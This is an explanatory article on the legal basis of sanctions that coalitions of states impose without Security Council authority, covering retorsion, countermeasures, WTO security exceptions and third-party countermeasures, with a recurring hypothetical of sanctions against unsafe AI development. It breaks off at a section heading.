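# Sanctions by coalitions of states outside the UN Security Council: authority, legitimacy, enforcement and use against unsafe AI development

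## What are sanctions outside the Security Council, and why do states use them?

A sanction is a non-military measure, usually economic, that states take to change, constrain or condemn another state's conduct. Typical sanctions are trade bans, freezes on bank accounts and other assets, entry bans on named officials, and aid cuts. The state or group that imposes a sanction is called the sender, and the state whose conduct it objects to is called the target.

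Only the United Nations Security Council can oblige every UN member to take part in sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision to do so. States therefore often act without it. Coalition sanctions are those that several states coordinate without a binding Council decision, such as the measures that the United States, the European Union and Canada imposed on Russia from March 2014 over its seizure of Crimea. Bogdanova (2022), in *Unilateral Sanctions in International Law and the Enforcement of Human Rights*, observes that lawyers have not firmly settled whether international law permits such sanctions. The same doubt applies to a newer idea, that a coalition might use sanctions to restrain a state that develops artificial intelligence unsafely.

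### How the Council imposes sanctions

The Security Council has fifteen members under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten to two-year terms.

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then choose measures under Article 41 that do not involve armed force. The article's examples are a complete or partial break in economic relations, the cutting of rail, sea, air, postal and radio links, and the severance of diplomatic relations. The Council's decisions are binding because members agree in Article 25 to accept and carry them out. The Council can also make recommendations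 under Article 39, which members have no such duty to follow. Article 48 allows the Council to require action from all members or only some, and Article 50 entitles a state that suffers special economic problems from carrying out the measures to consult the Council about them.

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act against a danger to the peace even if the target has broken no law. White, in *Autonomous and Collective Sanctions in the International Legal Order*, compares this to a domestic authority's power to pull down a building to stop a fire from spreading. A coalition outside the Council has no such power. If its sanctions would break a promise to the target, it usually has to show that the target broke the law first.

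Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes in favour of sanctions, including the concurring votes of all five permanent members. In practice an abstention does not block a decision, so a permanent member vetoes a draft by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but this rule does not cover sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. This comes close to ruling out Council sanctions over unsafe AI development, because the United States and China, both permanent members, are home to most of the companies that build the most capable models.

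A 2008 draft resolution on Zimbabwe shows the procedure. Zimbabwe held the second round of its presidential election on 27 June amid killings and beatings of opposition supporters, and African observer missions judged the elections neither free nor credible. Two weeks later twelve states proposed the draft, which is printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Sanctions Against Zimbabwe Leadership* (2008). Following the steps in the Charter, it determined that the situation threatened international peace and security in the region, invoked Chapter VII, and decided that all member states "shall" stop supplying arms to Zimbabwe. It would also have imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on President Robert Mugabe and thirteen senior officials, and set up a committee of Council members and a panel of four experts to monitor compliance.

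On 11 July nine members voted for the draft, five voted against and one abstained. Nine votes was the minimum needed to pass it, but the draft failed because China and Russia, which both hold vetoes, voted against it.

Much of the debate was about Article 39. Viet Nam and Libya argued that a dispute between Zimbabwean parties threatened no other country, and Russia accused the sponsors of pushing the Council beyond its Charter powers. Burkina Faso, which voted in favour, feared that the violence would spread, and the draft mentioned refugees in neighbouring states. Costa Rica noted that the Council had earlier treated a lack of democracy in Haiti and Sierra Leone as a reason to act. Whatever the motives for the two vetoes, the Article 39 objection had some legal basis, and a draft about a future danger would face it again.

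The states that wanted sanctions went ahead without the Council. According to Politicsweb's *EU Council's conclusions on Zimbabwe*, the EU's governments regretted the failed vote and declared themselves ready to take additional measures. Dawn's *EU expands Zimbabwe sanctions* (2008) reported that on 22 July EU foreign ministers added 37 people and four companies to an existing list of visa bans and asset freezes, which brought the number of people listed to 168. President Bush (2008), in *Statement on Signing an Executive Order Blocking Property of Additional Persons*, expanded the American sanctions on 25 July. The coalition could not bind other states to take part, as a Council resolution would have. South Africa, which borders Zimbabwe and had voted against the draft, had no duty to cooperate with the EU or the United States.

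States most often go outside the Council because of a veto. Bogdanova describes this happening again over Syria, where Russia and China blocked collective sanctions and other states tightened the ones they already had. But some states would act without the Council anyway. When the British government planned a sanctions law for after Brexit, it called sanctions a foreign policy and national security tool, and White points out that it felt no need to name a basis in international law for them.

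### The main terms

Lawyers disagree about what the word "sanction" covers, and Article 41 of the UN Charter uses the neutral word "measures". White would reserve "sanction" for what an international organisation does on behalf of a community of states, and treats what individual states do as self-help. Governments mostly use "sanction" for both.

An embargo is a ban on trade with the target, in everything or in one class of goods such as arms. The UN Human Rights Council notes in a study that people often use "trade embargo" for a combination of import and export restrictions. It contrasts these with the newer "smart" or "targeted" sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans, which are imposed on individuals who the sender thinks can influence a government's decisions. An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country only under licence. Many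 export controls apply to all destinations and are not a response to anyone's conduct. They become sanctions when the licensing authority refuses licences for exports to one country because of what its government has done.

A measure that is unfriendly but breaks no legal obligation is called retorsion. The United Nations International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies international law, gave as examples limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. A countermeasure would normally break an obligation to the target, but the law excuses it because it responds to the target's earlier breach.

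The same sanction can belong in either category, depending on what the sender has promised. If a state has never agreed to admit another's goods, it may ban them as an act of retorsion. If the two states have a trade agreement, the ban may break it, and the sender then needs an excuse. Hofer, in *The ‘Curiouser and Curiouser’ Legal Nature of Non-UN Sanctions*, therefore insists that lawyers have to classify sanctions case by case. In her example, Russia suspended a nuclear research agreement with the United States in 2016 and called the suspension a countermeasure to American sanctions. By calling it that, Russia implied that its own act needed an excuse and that the American sanctions were wrongful.

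Critics call sanctions that the Security Council did not authorise "unilateral coercive measures". UN bodies used the term for years without saying exactly what it covered. Alena Douhan, a Belarusian international lawyer, told a meeting that the Human Rights Council had called on states to stop such measures but had never defined them (UN Geneva, 2017). On the plainest reading, the term covers only measures by a single state. Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Rapporteur on the negative impact of unilateral coercive measures* describes them as economic measures taken by one country to influence another's policy.

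Many writers nevertheless include coalitions, because they focus on who authorised a measure more than on how many states joined it. *Unilateral coercive measures* (Douhan, 2021) examines sanctions that states and international organisations impose "without or beyond" the Security Council's authorisation. "Beyond" covers states and organisations that add their own restrictions to those the Security Council has already approved. By 2021 Douhan was the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

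Sanctions imposed by organisations are difficult to classify. Hofer calls them multilateral when they target one of the organisation's own members and unilateral when they target an outsider. This distinction makes sense if consent is what matters, because only members have accepted the organisation's rules. On this view, the EU's measures against Zimbabwe were unilateral, even though every EU government supported them. White, however, counts the EU's sanctions as collective because an organisation with its own legal powers adopts them. He does not count sanctions by a loose group of states as collective, noting that each state could have acted without the others.

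The UN Human Rights Council study says that each form of unilateral coercive measure needs a separate legal assessment, so the label does not determine whether a measure is lawful.

### Four grounds for acting without the Council

The simplest claim a coalition can make is that its members are free to choose their trading partners. Every state may end voluntary aid and may refuse to buy or sell where no treaty obliges it to trade, and states may do these things together. The claim rests on retorsion, so the coalition need not prove that the target broke the law, and in the International Law Commission's account the sender's motive makes no difference. But modern states have accepted many limits on this freedom in trade agreements, investment treaties and air transport agreements.

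A coalition that wants to go further may claim a right to take countermeasures, which suspend obligations it would otherwise have to honour. The target must first have committed a wrongful act, which it will usually deny. Countermeasures are also normally a response by the injured state, and most members of a coalition have suffered no injury of their own. In 2001 the International Law Commission deliberately left open whether such states may join in by taking what lawyers call third-party countermeasures.

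Authority may also come from a treaty or a regional charter. States can agree in advance that an organisation may penalise members that break its rules, which leaves those members little ground for complaint. A treaty provides less authority for sanctions against states that never signed it. The EU's treaties let it bind its own members to a common set of sanctions, but Zimbabwe is not a party to them, so the EU still needed one of the other grounds to sanction Zimbabwe. Article 53 of the UN Charter also forbids "enforcement action" by regional bodies without the Security Council's authorisation. In remarks recorded by the UN Human Rights Council, the jurist Abashidze argued from this article and Articles 39, 41 and 42 that sanctions by individual states or regional associations violate the Security Council's authority. States and organisations that impose such sanctions reject that reading.

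Finally, a coalition may rely on a recommendation of the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Articles 10, 11 and 14 let the Assembly recommend measures to states on almost any matter within the Charter. However, Article 12 bars it from doing so while the Security Council is exercising its functions over the same dispute, unless the Council asks, and Article 11 requires it to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. In 1950, in a resolution known as Uniting for Peace, the Assembly claimed a larger role for cases where a veto has prevented the Council from acting. Its recommendations still do not oblige states to impose sanctions.

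Coalitions often combine these grounds, and one set of sanctions may need several. If a coalition announces an aid cut and a treaty suspension in the same statement, the aid cut can be justified by the freedom to choose partners, while the suspension depends on the target's breach.

### Lawful, accepted, effective

Debates about sanctions tend to confuse legality, legitimacy and effectiveness. A sanction is legal if the sender breaks no obligation or if the law excuses the breach. It is legitimate, as political writers use the word, if other states accept it as rightful, and effective if it achieves what the sender wants. Governments under sanctions often call them illegal when they mean that the sanctions are unjust, and senders sometimes cite the number of states on their side as though it proved the sanctions legal.

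The sanctions on North Korea show that legal authority, wide acceptance and effectiveness don't always go together. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 under Chapter VII, which gives them the strongest legal authority available in international law. They also had wide acceptance, and the Council adopted the 2017 resolution unanimously. Yet according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022), the American representative told the Council on 26 May 2022 that North Korea had launched 23 ballistic missiles since the start of that year, six of them intercontinental. The sanctions had not stopped the programme, though the launches don't show how far it would have gone without them. At the same meeting, thirteen members voted to tighten the sanctions, but China and Russia, which had supported the earlier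 ones, vetoed the draft and denounced further pressure as inhumane. The earlier resolutions remained binding despite this loss of support.

The sanctions on Zimbabwe included a travel ban, which is among the legally safest sanctions a coalition can choose because states ordinarily decide for themselves which foreigners may enter. Even so, the Southern African Development Community, the organisation of Zimbabwe's neighbours, had appealed in March 2007 for an end to all forms of sanctions on the country. Mugabe and the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, had reached a deal by the time the EU widened its list, but South Africa had been mediating between them throughout, so it is hard to say whether the sanctions worked.

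Whether sanctions worked also depends on what the sender was trying to do. Hofer lists coercion, constraint, punishment and signalling disapproval as purposes, and a freeze that changes no policy may still deprive a government of money or make a protest credible. The purpose also matters legally, because a countermeasure must aim to get the target to stop its wrongful act and repair the harm. A coalition that breaks an obligation by sanctioning a state purely to punish it may get what it wanted and still have no legal defence.

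## Which sanctions may any group of states impose without special authority?

A coalition needs no special authority for retorsion, meaning sanctions that breach no legal obligation, because a group of states may do together whatever each member may lawfully do alone. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, confirmed in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue them.

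Many such obligations exist only between particular pairs of states. Germany and the United Kingdom have investment treaties with China, but the United States has none. If all three froze the assets of the same Chinese company, Germany and the United Kingdom might break a treaty while the United States would not. A coalition therefore has to check every measure against each member's commitments. Governments rarely publish this reasoning. Bogdanova, drawing on work by the lawyer Tom Ruys, notes that they often leave open whether they regard a sanction as retorsion or as a countermeasure, so past practice is a poor guide to the boundary between the two.

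A sanction that breaks no obligation to the target may still wrong another state. Tzanakopoulos, in *State Responsibility for "Targeted Sanctions"*, thinks the legal difficulty is greatest when those imposing sanctions demand that companies in third countries obey them too.

### Economic pressure and the Nicaragua judgment

Nicaragua sued the United States mainly over the mining of its ports and American support for the contras, an armed rebel movement. It also complained that the United States had stopped economic aid in April 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent in 1983, and declared a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these economic measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they violated the principle of non-intervention, a rule of customary law that binds states without a treaty.

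The Court said that intervention is unlawful if it concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion. The rule applies to groups of states as well as single ones. The Court found that support for the contras met both conditions. It rejected the economic complaint in one sentence, which said it could not regard such action as a breach of the principle.

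The judges gave no reasons for that sentence. They had already found that the United States was using the contras to coerce Nicaragua over matters it was entitled to decide freely, so the most likely explanation is that they did not consider the loss of aid and trade coercive. But their finding on aid and trade covers only the measures that Nicaragua complained of, and some lawyers argue that harsher pressure could still be unlawful. In their view, a sanction is unlawful when it leaves the target no real choice and aims to dictate a decision that belongs to the target alone.

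The best support for this argument is the General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which condemns economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The Court has treated parts of the declaration as evidence of customary law. Governments that organise boycotts also tend to offer a specific justification. Defenders of the Arab boycott of Israel, for instance, cited self-defence and the rights of the Palestinians rather than a freedom not to trade.

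One point against this argument is that the states that drafted the UN Charter in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to prohibit economic measures alongside military force. Nobody has since established how severe pressure must be to count as coercion, and Bogdanova concludes that no general ban on unilateral economic measures has emerged. Target states usually sue over treaties, which suggests that they doubt the argument too, but this is limited evidence because a state can sue only where a court has jurisdiction. Iran's 2018 case against American sanctions, Tzanakopoulos explains, raised no claim under customary law because the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction came from a treaty and covered only disputes about that treaty.

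A coalition that merely stops trading is therefore unlikely to lose on this ground. The risk would grow if its members controlled nearly all the supply of something the target could not replace, and used that control to demand a change in a domestic programme. A state under pressure to stop training an AI model would probably argue that the decision was its own. It could cite the Court's statement in the Nicaragua case that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The coalition would then have to identify a legal duty that the programme violated.

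### Promises that limit the freedom to stop trading

The United States lost on the 1985 embargo for a different reason. In a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, the two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce, and either party had to give a year's written notice to leave. The United States gave notice on the day it declared the embargo. The judges held by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke the treaty, according to the International Court of Justice's summary. They did not think the cut in the sugar quota was severe enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and they regarded aid as voluntary in all but exceptional circumstances. If the United States had waited out the year, this treaty would no longer have prohibited the embargo.

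Iran's 2018 case concerned a similar agreement, the 1955 Treaty of Amity with the United States. According to Tzanakopoulos, Iran relied on its promises not to take unreasonable or discriminatory measures, not to restrict transfers of funds, and to maintain freedom of commerce. He thinks that without the treaty, the American sanctions would probably not have broken any obligation to Iran.

Investment treaties protect one state's companies and individuals when they invest in another. They commonly promise fair treatment, free transfer of funds and compensation for expropriation. Many also let investors bring arbitration claims themselves, so a state that freezes a foreign company's assets may face a claim for damages even if the company's government does nothing. Only some of these treaties contain exceptions for security measures. Many continue to protect existing investments for ten years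 or more after a party withdraws, so leaving one shortly before imposing sanctions is impractical.

The widest trade obligations come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the WTO. Under Article I, a member that gives one country's goods a favourable tariff must give the same tariff to like goods from every other member. Under Article XI, members may tax imports and exports but generally may not ban them or limit their quantity through quotas or licences. If a member bans steel from one WTO member but keeps buying it from others, it breaks both rules unless an exception applies. A parallel agreement on services could matter to a coalition that wanted to cut off access to cloud computing.

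Each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory and may close it to foreign aircraft unless it has agreed to let them pass. States have exchanged rights of passage in the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a separate agreement on transit, and many bilateral agreements. When Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017, Qatar complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The four states argued that the dispute was really about Qatar's wider conduct and was outside the council's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2020 and let the complaint proceed, but the parties settled before anyone ruled on whether the closures were lawful.

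Customary law protects state property even without a treaty. Courts ordinarily may not seize another state's property to satisfy a judgment, and protection is especially strong for central-bank reserves. Lawyers disagree about whether the same immunity restrains a government that freezes reserves by executive order, without a court. The freeze may be lawful retorsion if immunity protects property only from courts, but it is a breach that needs a legal excuse if immunity protects property from any official constraint.

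### The security exception in trade law

A coalition that breaks GATT rules will usually invoke Article XXI, the agreement's security exception. Paragraph (b) permits a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, to arms or to other goods that supply a military, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

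In 2019, a panel of trade judges ruled for the first time on how far it could review a claim under the GATT's security exception, a question left open for decades. In that case, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail, and required those bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to enter from Belarus. Ukraine complained that this broke the GATT's guarantee of free transit. Russia answered that it alone could judge its security interests and that the panel could only note that it had invoked the exception.

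The panel rejected that answer and decided for itself whether a war or emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. It defined an emergency as armed conflict or the danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences alone were not enough.

The panel gave Russia much more freedom on the remaining questions. A state may define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith and explains them well enough to show that they are genuine. The panel took these interests to be the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats. The measure must also be plausibly connected to these interests. If it is, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

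Russia met this test and won. Part of the evidence for the emergency was that other countries had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine since 2014, so those sanctions helped to excuse Russia's own trade restrictions. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, presents evidence that Russia had obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith. It also leaves open whether a state should have to prove more when the dispute is far removed from armed conflict. A coalition's sanctions over a risky AI project would probably involve such a dispute.

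Later panels showed that the exception has limits. In 2020 a panel reviewing Saudi Arabia's conduct during its dispute with Qatar accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop its law firms from representing a Qatari broadcaster. But it found that the exception did not cover Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes, because that failure had no plausible connection with the emergency.

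In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in a series of cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each challenged American tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The United States argued that surplus production abroad was weakening its metal industries and thereby its security. The panels held that an emergency must be comparable in gravity to war in its effect on international relations, and that a glut of steel was not. Another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", introduced after China tightened its control over the territory. The panel acknowledged the American concerns but found no breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations.

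A coalition that acted early against a dangerous AI programme would have difficulty meeting these standards. If its members were otherwise trading normally with the target, a panel could treat that as evidence that no emergency existed. The coalition would have a better chance under the clause about military supplies if the goods it withheld, such as advanced chips, plausibly served the target's armed forces.

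### The American view and the failure of appeals

The United States maintains that Article XXI is "self-judging", meaning that only the state invoking it can decide whether it applies. It reads the words "which it considers" as governing all of paragraph (b), including the three listed situations. The 2019 panel thought this reading would make the list pointless, since a state could claim an emergency whenever it wanted.

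The Nicaragua judgment gives some support to the American reading. The 1956 friendship treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and the Court decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaragua had become a threat in May 1985, since Nicaragua's policies and American criticism of them had been much the same for four years. To explain why it could review necessity, the Court contrasted the treaty with the GATT, which refers to what a state "considers necessary". The contrast suggests that a GATT member has more freedom to judge necessity, but it does not settle who decides whether there is an emergency.

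Nicaragua had also complained about the embargo under the GATT. The panel's instructions barred it from judging whether the United States had properly invoked Article XXI, so it could not decide whether the embargo was lawful. According to GATT (1986), the United States held that these instructions had been drafted for that dispute alone.

The United States can now avoid a binding ruling more easily. A party that loses before a WTO panel may appeal to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. It has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. Losing parties therefore appeal "into the void", which leaves the dispute unresolved (Lester, *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*). The United States did this with the steel, aluminium and Hong Kong rulings. It did so again after losing a case about tax credits in January 2026, according to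 Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026).

There is little sign of change. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative said that WTO members had not addressed its fundamental concerns. On 23 June the United States blocked a request from 130 members to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. It was the 98th such block, according to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026).

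Members of the same coalition could face different legal risks. The EU, Canada, Japan, Australia, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves while the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear them, but the United States and Russia have not joined. If the EU and the United States imposed the same import ban on China, China could obtain a final ruling against the EU, while the United States could prevent one in its own case by appealing to the Appellate Body. That would not make the American ban any more lawful, but China would have no WTO authorisation to retaliate against it.

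### Why a Council decision overrides treaties and a coalition's does not

States do not face these difficulties when the Security Council orders the sanctions. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations, which include carrying out the Council's decisions, prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. A state that complies with a Council-ordered trade ban can therefore disregard a conflicting promise in a commercial treaty.

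The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1992. Libya had asked it for interim protection against British and American pressure to surrender two men suspected of the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Libya argued that a treaty on crimes against aircraft allowed it to try the men itself. The Security Council ordered sanctions on Libya while the case was pending, and the Court then refused the request because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty.

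The same rule may explain why Iran sued only in 2018. Tzanakopoulos points out that earlier American sanctions largely overlapped with those the Council had ordered. If Iran had sued over those, the United States could have argued that the Charter required them. That argument covers only measures the Council ordered, and a state must justify any others separately.

A coalition cannot give itself this protection. Its members may promise one another to impose sanctions, in a communiqué or even a binding treaty, but they cannot remove the target's rights under a different agreement. They also cannot rely on Article XXI(c) of the GATT, which permits action "in pursuance of" obligations under the Charter to maintain peace and security. In the Nicaragua case, the Court read a similar clause as covering only measures that a state must take to avoid a breach, which excludes sanctions that a state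 has volunteered to impose.

### Classifying a package of four measures

Suppose several states want to stop another state from training an AI model they consider dangerous. They refuse export licences for advanced chips, ban imports of the target's goods, close their airspace to its aircraft and freeze its central bank's reserves. The target belongs to the WTO and has aviation agreements with each of them, and the Security Council has not ordered any sanctions.

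| Measure | Obligation at stake | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of export licences | GATT Article XI, on export restrictions; Article I, if other countries still receive licences | Security exception for goods that supply a military establishment, or for an emergency |
| Import ban | GATT Articles I and XI | Security exception for an emergency |
| Overflight ban | Transit rights in aviation agreements | Emergency clauses in those agreements; otherwise a countermeasure |
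| Central-bank asset freeze | Immunity of state property, if it applies to executive freezes | Countermeasure |

Refusing licences is the easiest of the four to defend because advanced chips have military uses. The coalition can say it is withholding supplies from the target's armed forces. Its case would weaken if its statements described the danger as a civilian accident. Security interests may include preventing such an accident, but the clause on military supplies would fit the facts less well.

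An import ban on furniture or clothing deprives the target of income without withholding anything from its army, so the coalition would have to show an emergency in international relations. The 2022 rulings set a high threshold for that. Using tariffs instead of a ban would avoid Article XI, but singling out one country for higher tariffs would still break Article I.

The legality of the overflight ban depends largely on the text of each aviation agreement. The Chicago Convention allows a state to close its airspace temporarily in an emergency, but only if it treats aircraft of all foreign nationalities alike, so this clause cannot justify a ban on one country. A state that declares a national emergency and notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization has more freedom. A coalition that can wait could end its bilateral agreements by giving notice, often of a year. China and Russia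 are not parties to the separate multilateral agreement on transit, so once the bilateral agreements had ended, a ban on their scheduled airlines would be retorsion.

The freeze on reserves is the hardest measure to classify, and the same problem arose when Western governments froze Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. If immunity does not restrain executive action, the coalition may need no legal excuse unless a treaty protects the funds. If immunity does apply, Article XXI cannot justify the freeze, because it excuses only breaches of the GATT. The coalition would then have to defend the freeze as a countermeasure, which requires proving that the target broke international law first.

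## May states that were not injured suspend their obligations to a wrongdoer?

A coalition that relies on countermeasures must prove that the target broke the law, and its members must have a right to respond to the breach. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine gained the right to suspend obligations it owed to Russia. Lawyers disagree about whether Canada and Japan, which Russia had not attacked, gained the same right.

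The International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. Jackson and Paddeu write in *The Countermeasures of Others* that this broadly includes the rules on countermeasures, though some governments doubt that a state must always give notice and offer negotiations before taking countermeasures.

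### Who may respond to a breach

Under Article 42, a state is injured if the wrongdoer breaches an obligation owed to that state individually, such as a promise in a bilateral air agreement. A state is also injured if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to many states but the breach affects that state in particular, as when one country's illegal dumping at sea fouls another's beaches. Finally, some obligations only work if everyone keeps them. If one party to a disarmament treaty secretly rearms, it changes the position of every other party, so each of them counts as injured. The lawyer N. J. Calamita has argued that Iran's breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty injured all the other parties to the treaty in this way.

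Article 48 gives a smaller role to states that are not injured. Any state may invoke the wrongdoer's responsibility for breaching an obligation *erga omnes*, a duty owed to the international community as a whole. In a 1970 judgment, the International Court of Justice gave examples that included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. No court has added a ban on unsafe AI development to these examples.

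The parties to a treaty have a similar right when a state breaches an obligation *erga omnes partes*, meaning one owed to all of them in their common interest. Belgium relied on this right in a case against Senegal, where Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, was living in exile. The Court held in 2012 that every party to the UN convention against torture had a legal interest in Senegal's compliance with its duty to investigate Habré and to prosecute him if it did not extradite him.

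A state acting under Article 48 may demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer repair the harm to its victims. The article does not settle what the state may do if the wrongdoer refuses.

### What an injured state may do

Articles 49 to 53 regulate countermeasures by injured states, which may take them only to make the wrongdoer stop the breach and repair the harm. Greece objected to NATO membership for its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia, and told the International Court of Justice that the objection was a countermeasure to its neighbour's breaches of an agreement between them. In 2011 the Court was not persuaded that Greece had been trying to end those breaches.

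The injured state may suspend its obligation only temporarily and, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume performance later. The obligation need not be related to the breach, so the state could respond to a violation of a fishing treaty by closing its airports to the wrongdoer's airlines. Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that involve force, violate fundamental human rights or peremptory norms (rules that allow no exceptions), or take the form of reprisals that humanitarian law forbids. Under the same article, embassies and diplomats remain inviolable, and the two states must still follow any procedure they have agreed for settling disputes.

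Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking account of the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube, but Hungary later abandoned its part of the work. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

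Proportionality is harder to judge when many states act at once. Ten states might each take a modest measure and together do far more harm than the breach warranted. Partly for this reason, when the Commission considered countermeasures by uninjured states, it proposed requiring those states to cooperate.

Article 52 requires the injured state to call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice that it will take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving notice. It must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has stopped and a court with power to bind both sides is hearing the dispute. Article 53 requires it to end them once the wrongdoer has met its obligations, including the duty to make reparation. If the target never broke the law, the countermeasure is itself a breach, even if the state taking it sincerely believed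 otherwise.

### Why the Commission left the question open

In 2000 the Commission proposed a draft Article 54 that would have let uninjured states take countermeasures over breaches of obligations owed to them collectively. An uninjured state could act at the request and on behalf of an injured state. If the breach was serious and the wrongdoer owed the obligation to the international community as a whole, any state could act for the benefit of the victims.

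Governments discussed in the General Assembly's legal committee whether states that were not injured may suspend their obligations to a wrongdoer. Jackson and Paddeu count thirty-five states that addressed the idea, of which six supported it, thirteen opposed it and ten were cautious. Some of the other statements were hard to interpret. The lawyer Christian Tams sees more support in the same debate and thinks that most governments could have accepted the draft.

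Much of the opposition came from experience of reprisals, which powerful states had often used against weaker ones, sometimes over trivial claims. A committee of jurists from the Americas had once listed fourteen Western interventions in Latin America alone. China feared that the draft would provide a pretext for power politics, and Algeria wanted an institution to control any collective countermeasures. But Mongolia regretted the loss of the draft because it thought a small state might need others to act on its behalf. Poland, one of the thirteen opponents, acknowledged a trend towards such countermeasures and wanted some international control over them.

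At Britain's suggestion, and with US support, the Commission replaced the draft with a saving clause, a provision that leaves the question open. Under the final Article 54, the rules on countermeasures do not affect the right of an uninjured state to take "lawful measures" to end a breach and obtain reparation for the victims. The Commission explained that the practice was sparse, involved few states and showed no clearly recognised right. Some lawyers think the word "lawful" excludes countermeasures, which by definition break an obligation. Others consider the wording neutral, since a justified countermeasure is lawful too.

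### The case for third-party countermeasures

Supporters of third-party countermeasures argue that obligations *erga omnes* mean little without them. If a government massacres its own citizens, there may be no injured state. If it invades a weak neighbour, the neighbour may hold few of the invader's assets and have little trade to cut off, and a veto may keep the Security Council from acting.

Supporters also say that uninjured states have suspended obligations to wrongdoers for decades. Martin Dawidowicz, whose 2017 book is among the fullest surveys of the practice, concludes that customary law now permits these third-party countermeasures. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, drew heavily on his examples in *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022), a note for member states' lawyers after the invasion of Ukraine.

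In 1960 Ghana and Malaya, now part of Malaysia, imposed trade embargoes on South Africa because of apartheid. Both acknowledged that the embargoes broke their GATT obligations but considered them lawful. Seven more African and Asian states followed over the next four years. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States, Britain, France and three other Western states denied landing rights to the Soviet airline Aeroflot and the Polish airline LOT, contrary to their air agreements. In 1998 the EU banned flights by Yugoslav airlines because of abuses in Kosovo.

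In a more recent example, Belarus used a false bomb threat in May 2021 to force down an airliner flying from Athens to Vilnius, then arrested an opposition blogger on board. The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines. When Belarus complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European Commission instructed its representative to call the closure a countermeasure and to say that member states had been injured both directly and "as members of the international community as a whole". The case is useful evidence because the EU named its legal basis. But the flight connected two EU countries, so some members had a claim of their own and the EU did not have to rely on third-party countermeasures alone.

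The EU closed its airspace to Russian aircraft on 28 February 2022 in response to Russia's breach against Ukraine. The European External Action Service concluded that only a third-party countermeasure could justify the closure. It said customary law had developed far enough since 2001 to put such measures "on safe ground".

That conclusion deserves some caution, since the EU was defending its own sanctions. Dawidowicz's list includes the Swiss and American freezes of Libyan central-bank assets in 2011, the asset freezes against Syrian leaders and the economic sanctions on Russia in 2014. In the note, the EU's lawyers thought that these measures broke no obligation or that a treaty exception covered them. If they were right, these measures don't belong on the list, because they are not evidence that states accept that uninjured states may suspend their obligations to a wrongdoer.

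The note relies on the Arab League's suspension of Libya in 2011 rather than on the Libyan asset freezes. The Security Council, including Russia and China, voted unanimously for a resolution that welcomed the League's condemnation of Libya, and the EU's lawyers read the vote as tacit support for third-party countermeasures. The inference is weak, because a government can welcome a condemnation without having a view on countermeasures.

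### The case against

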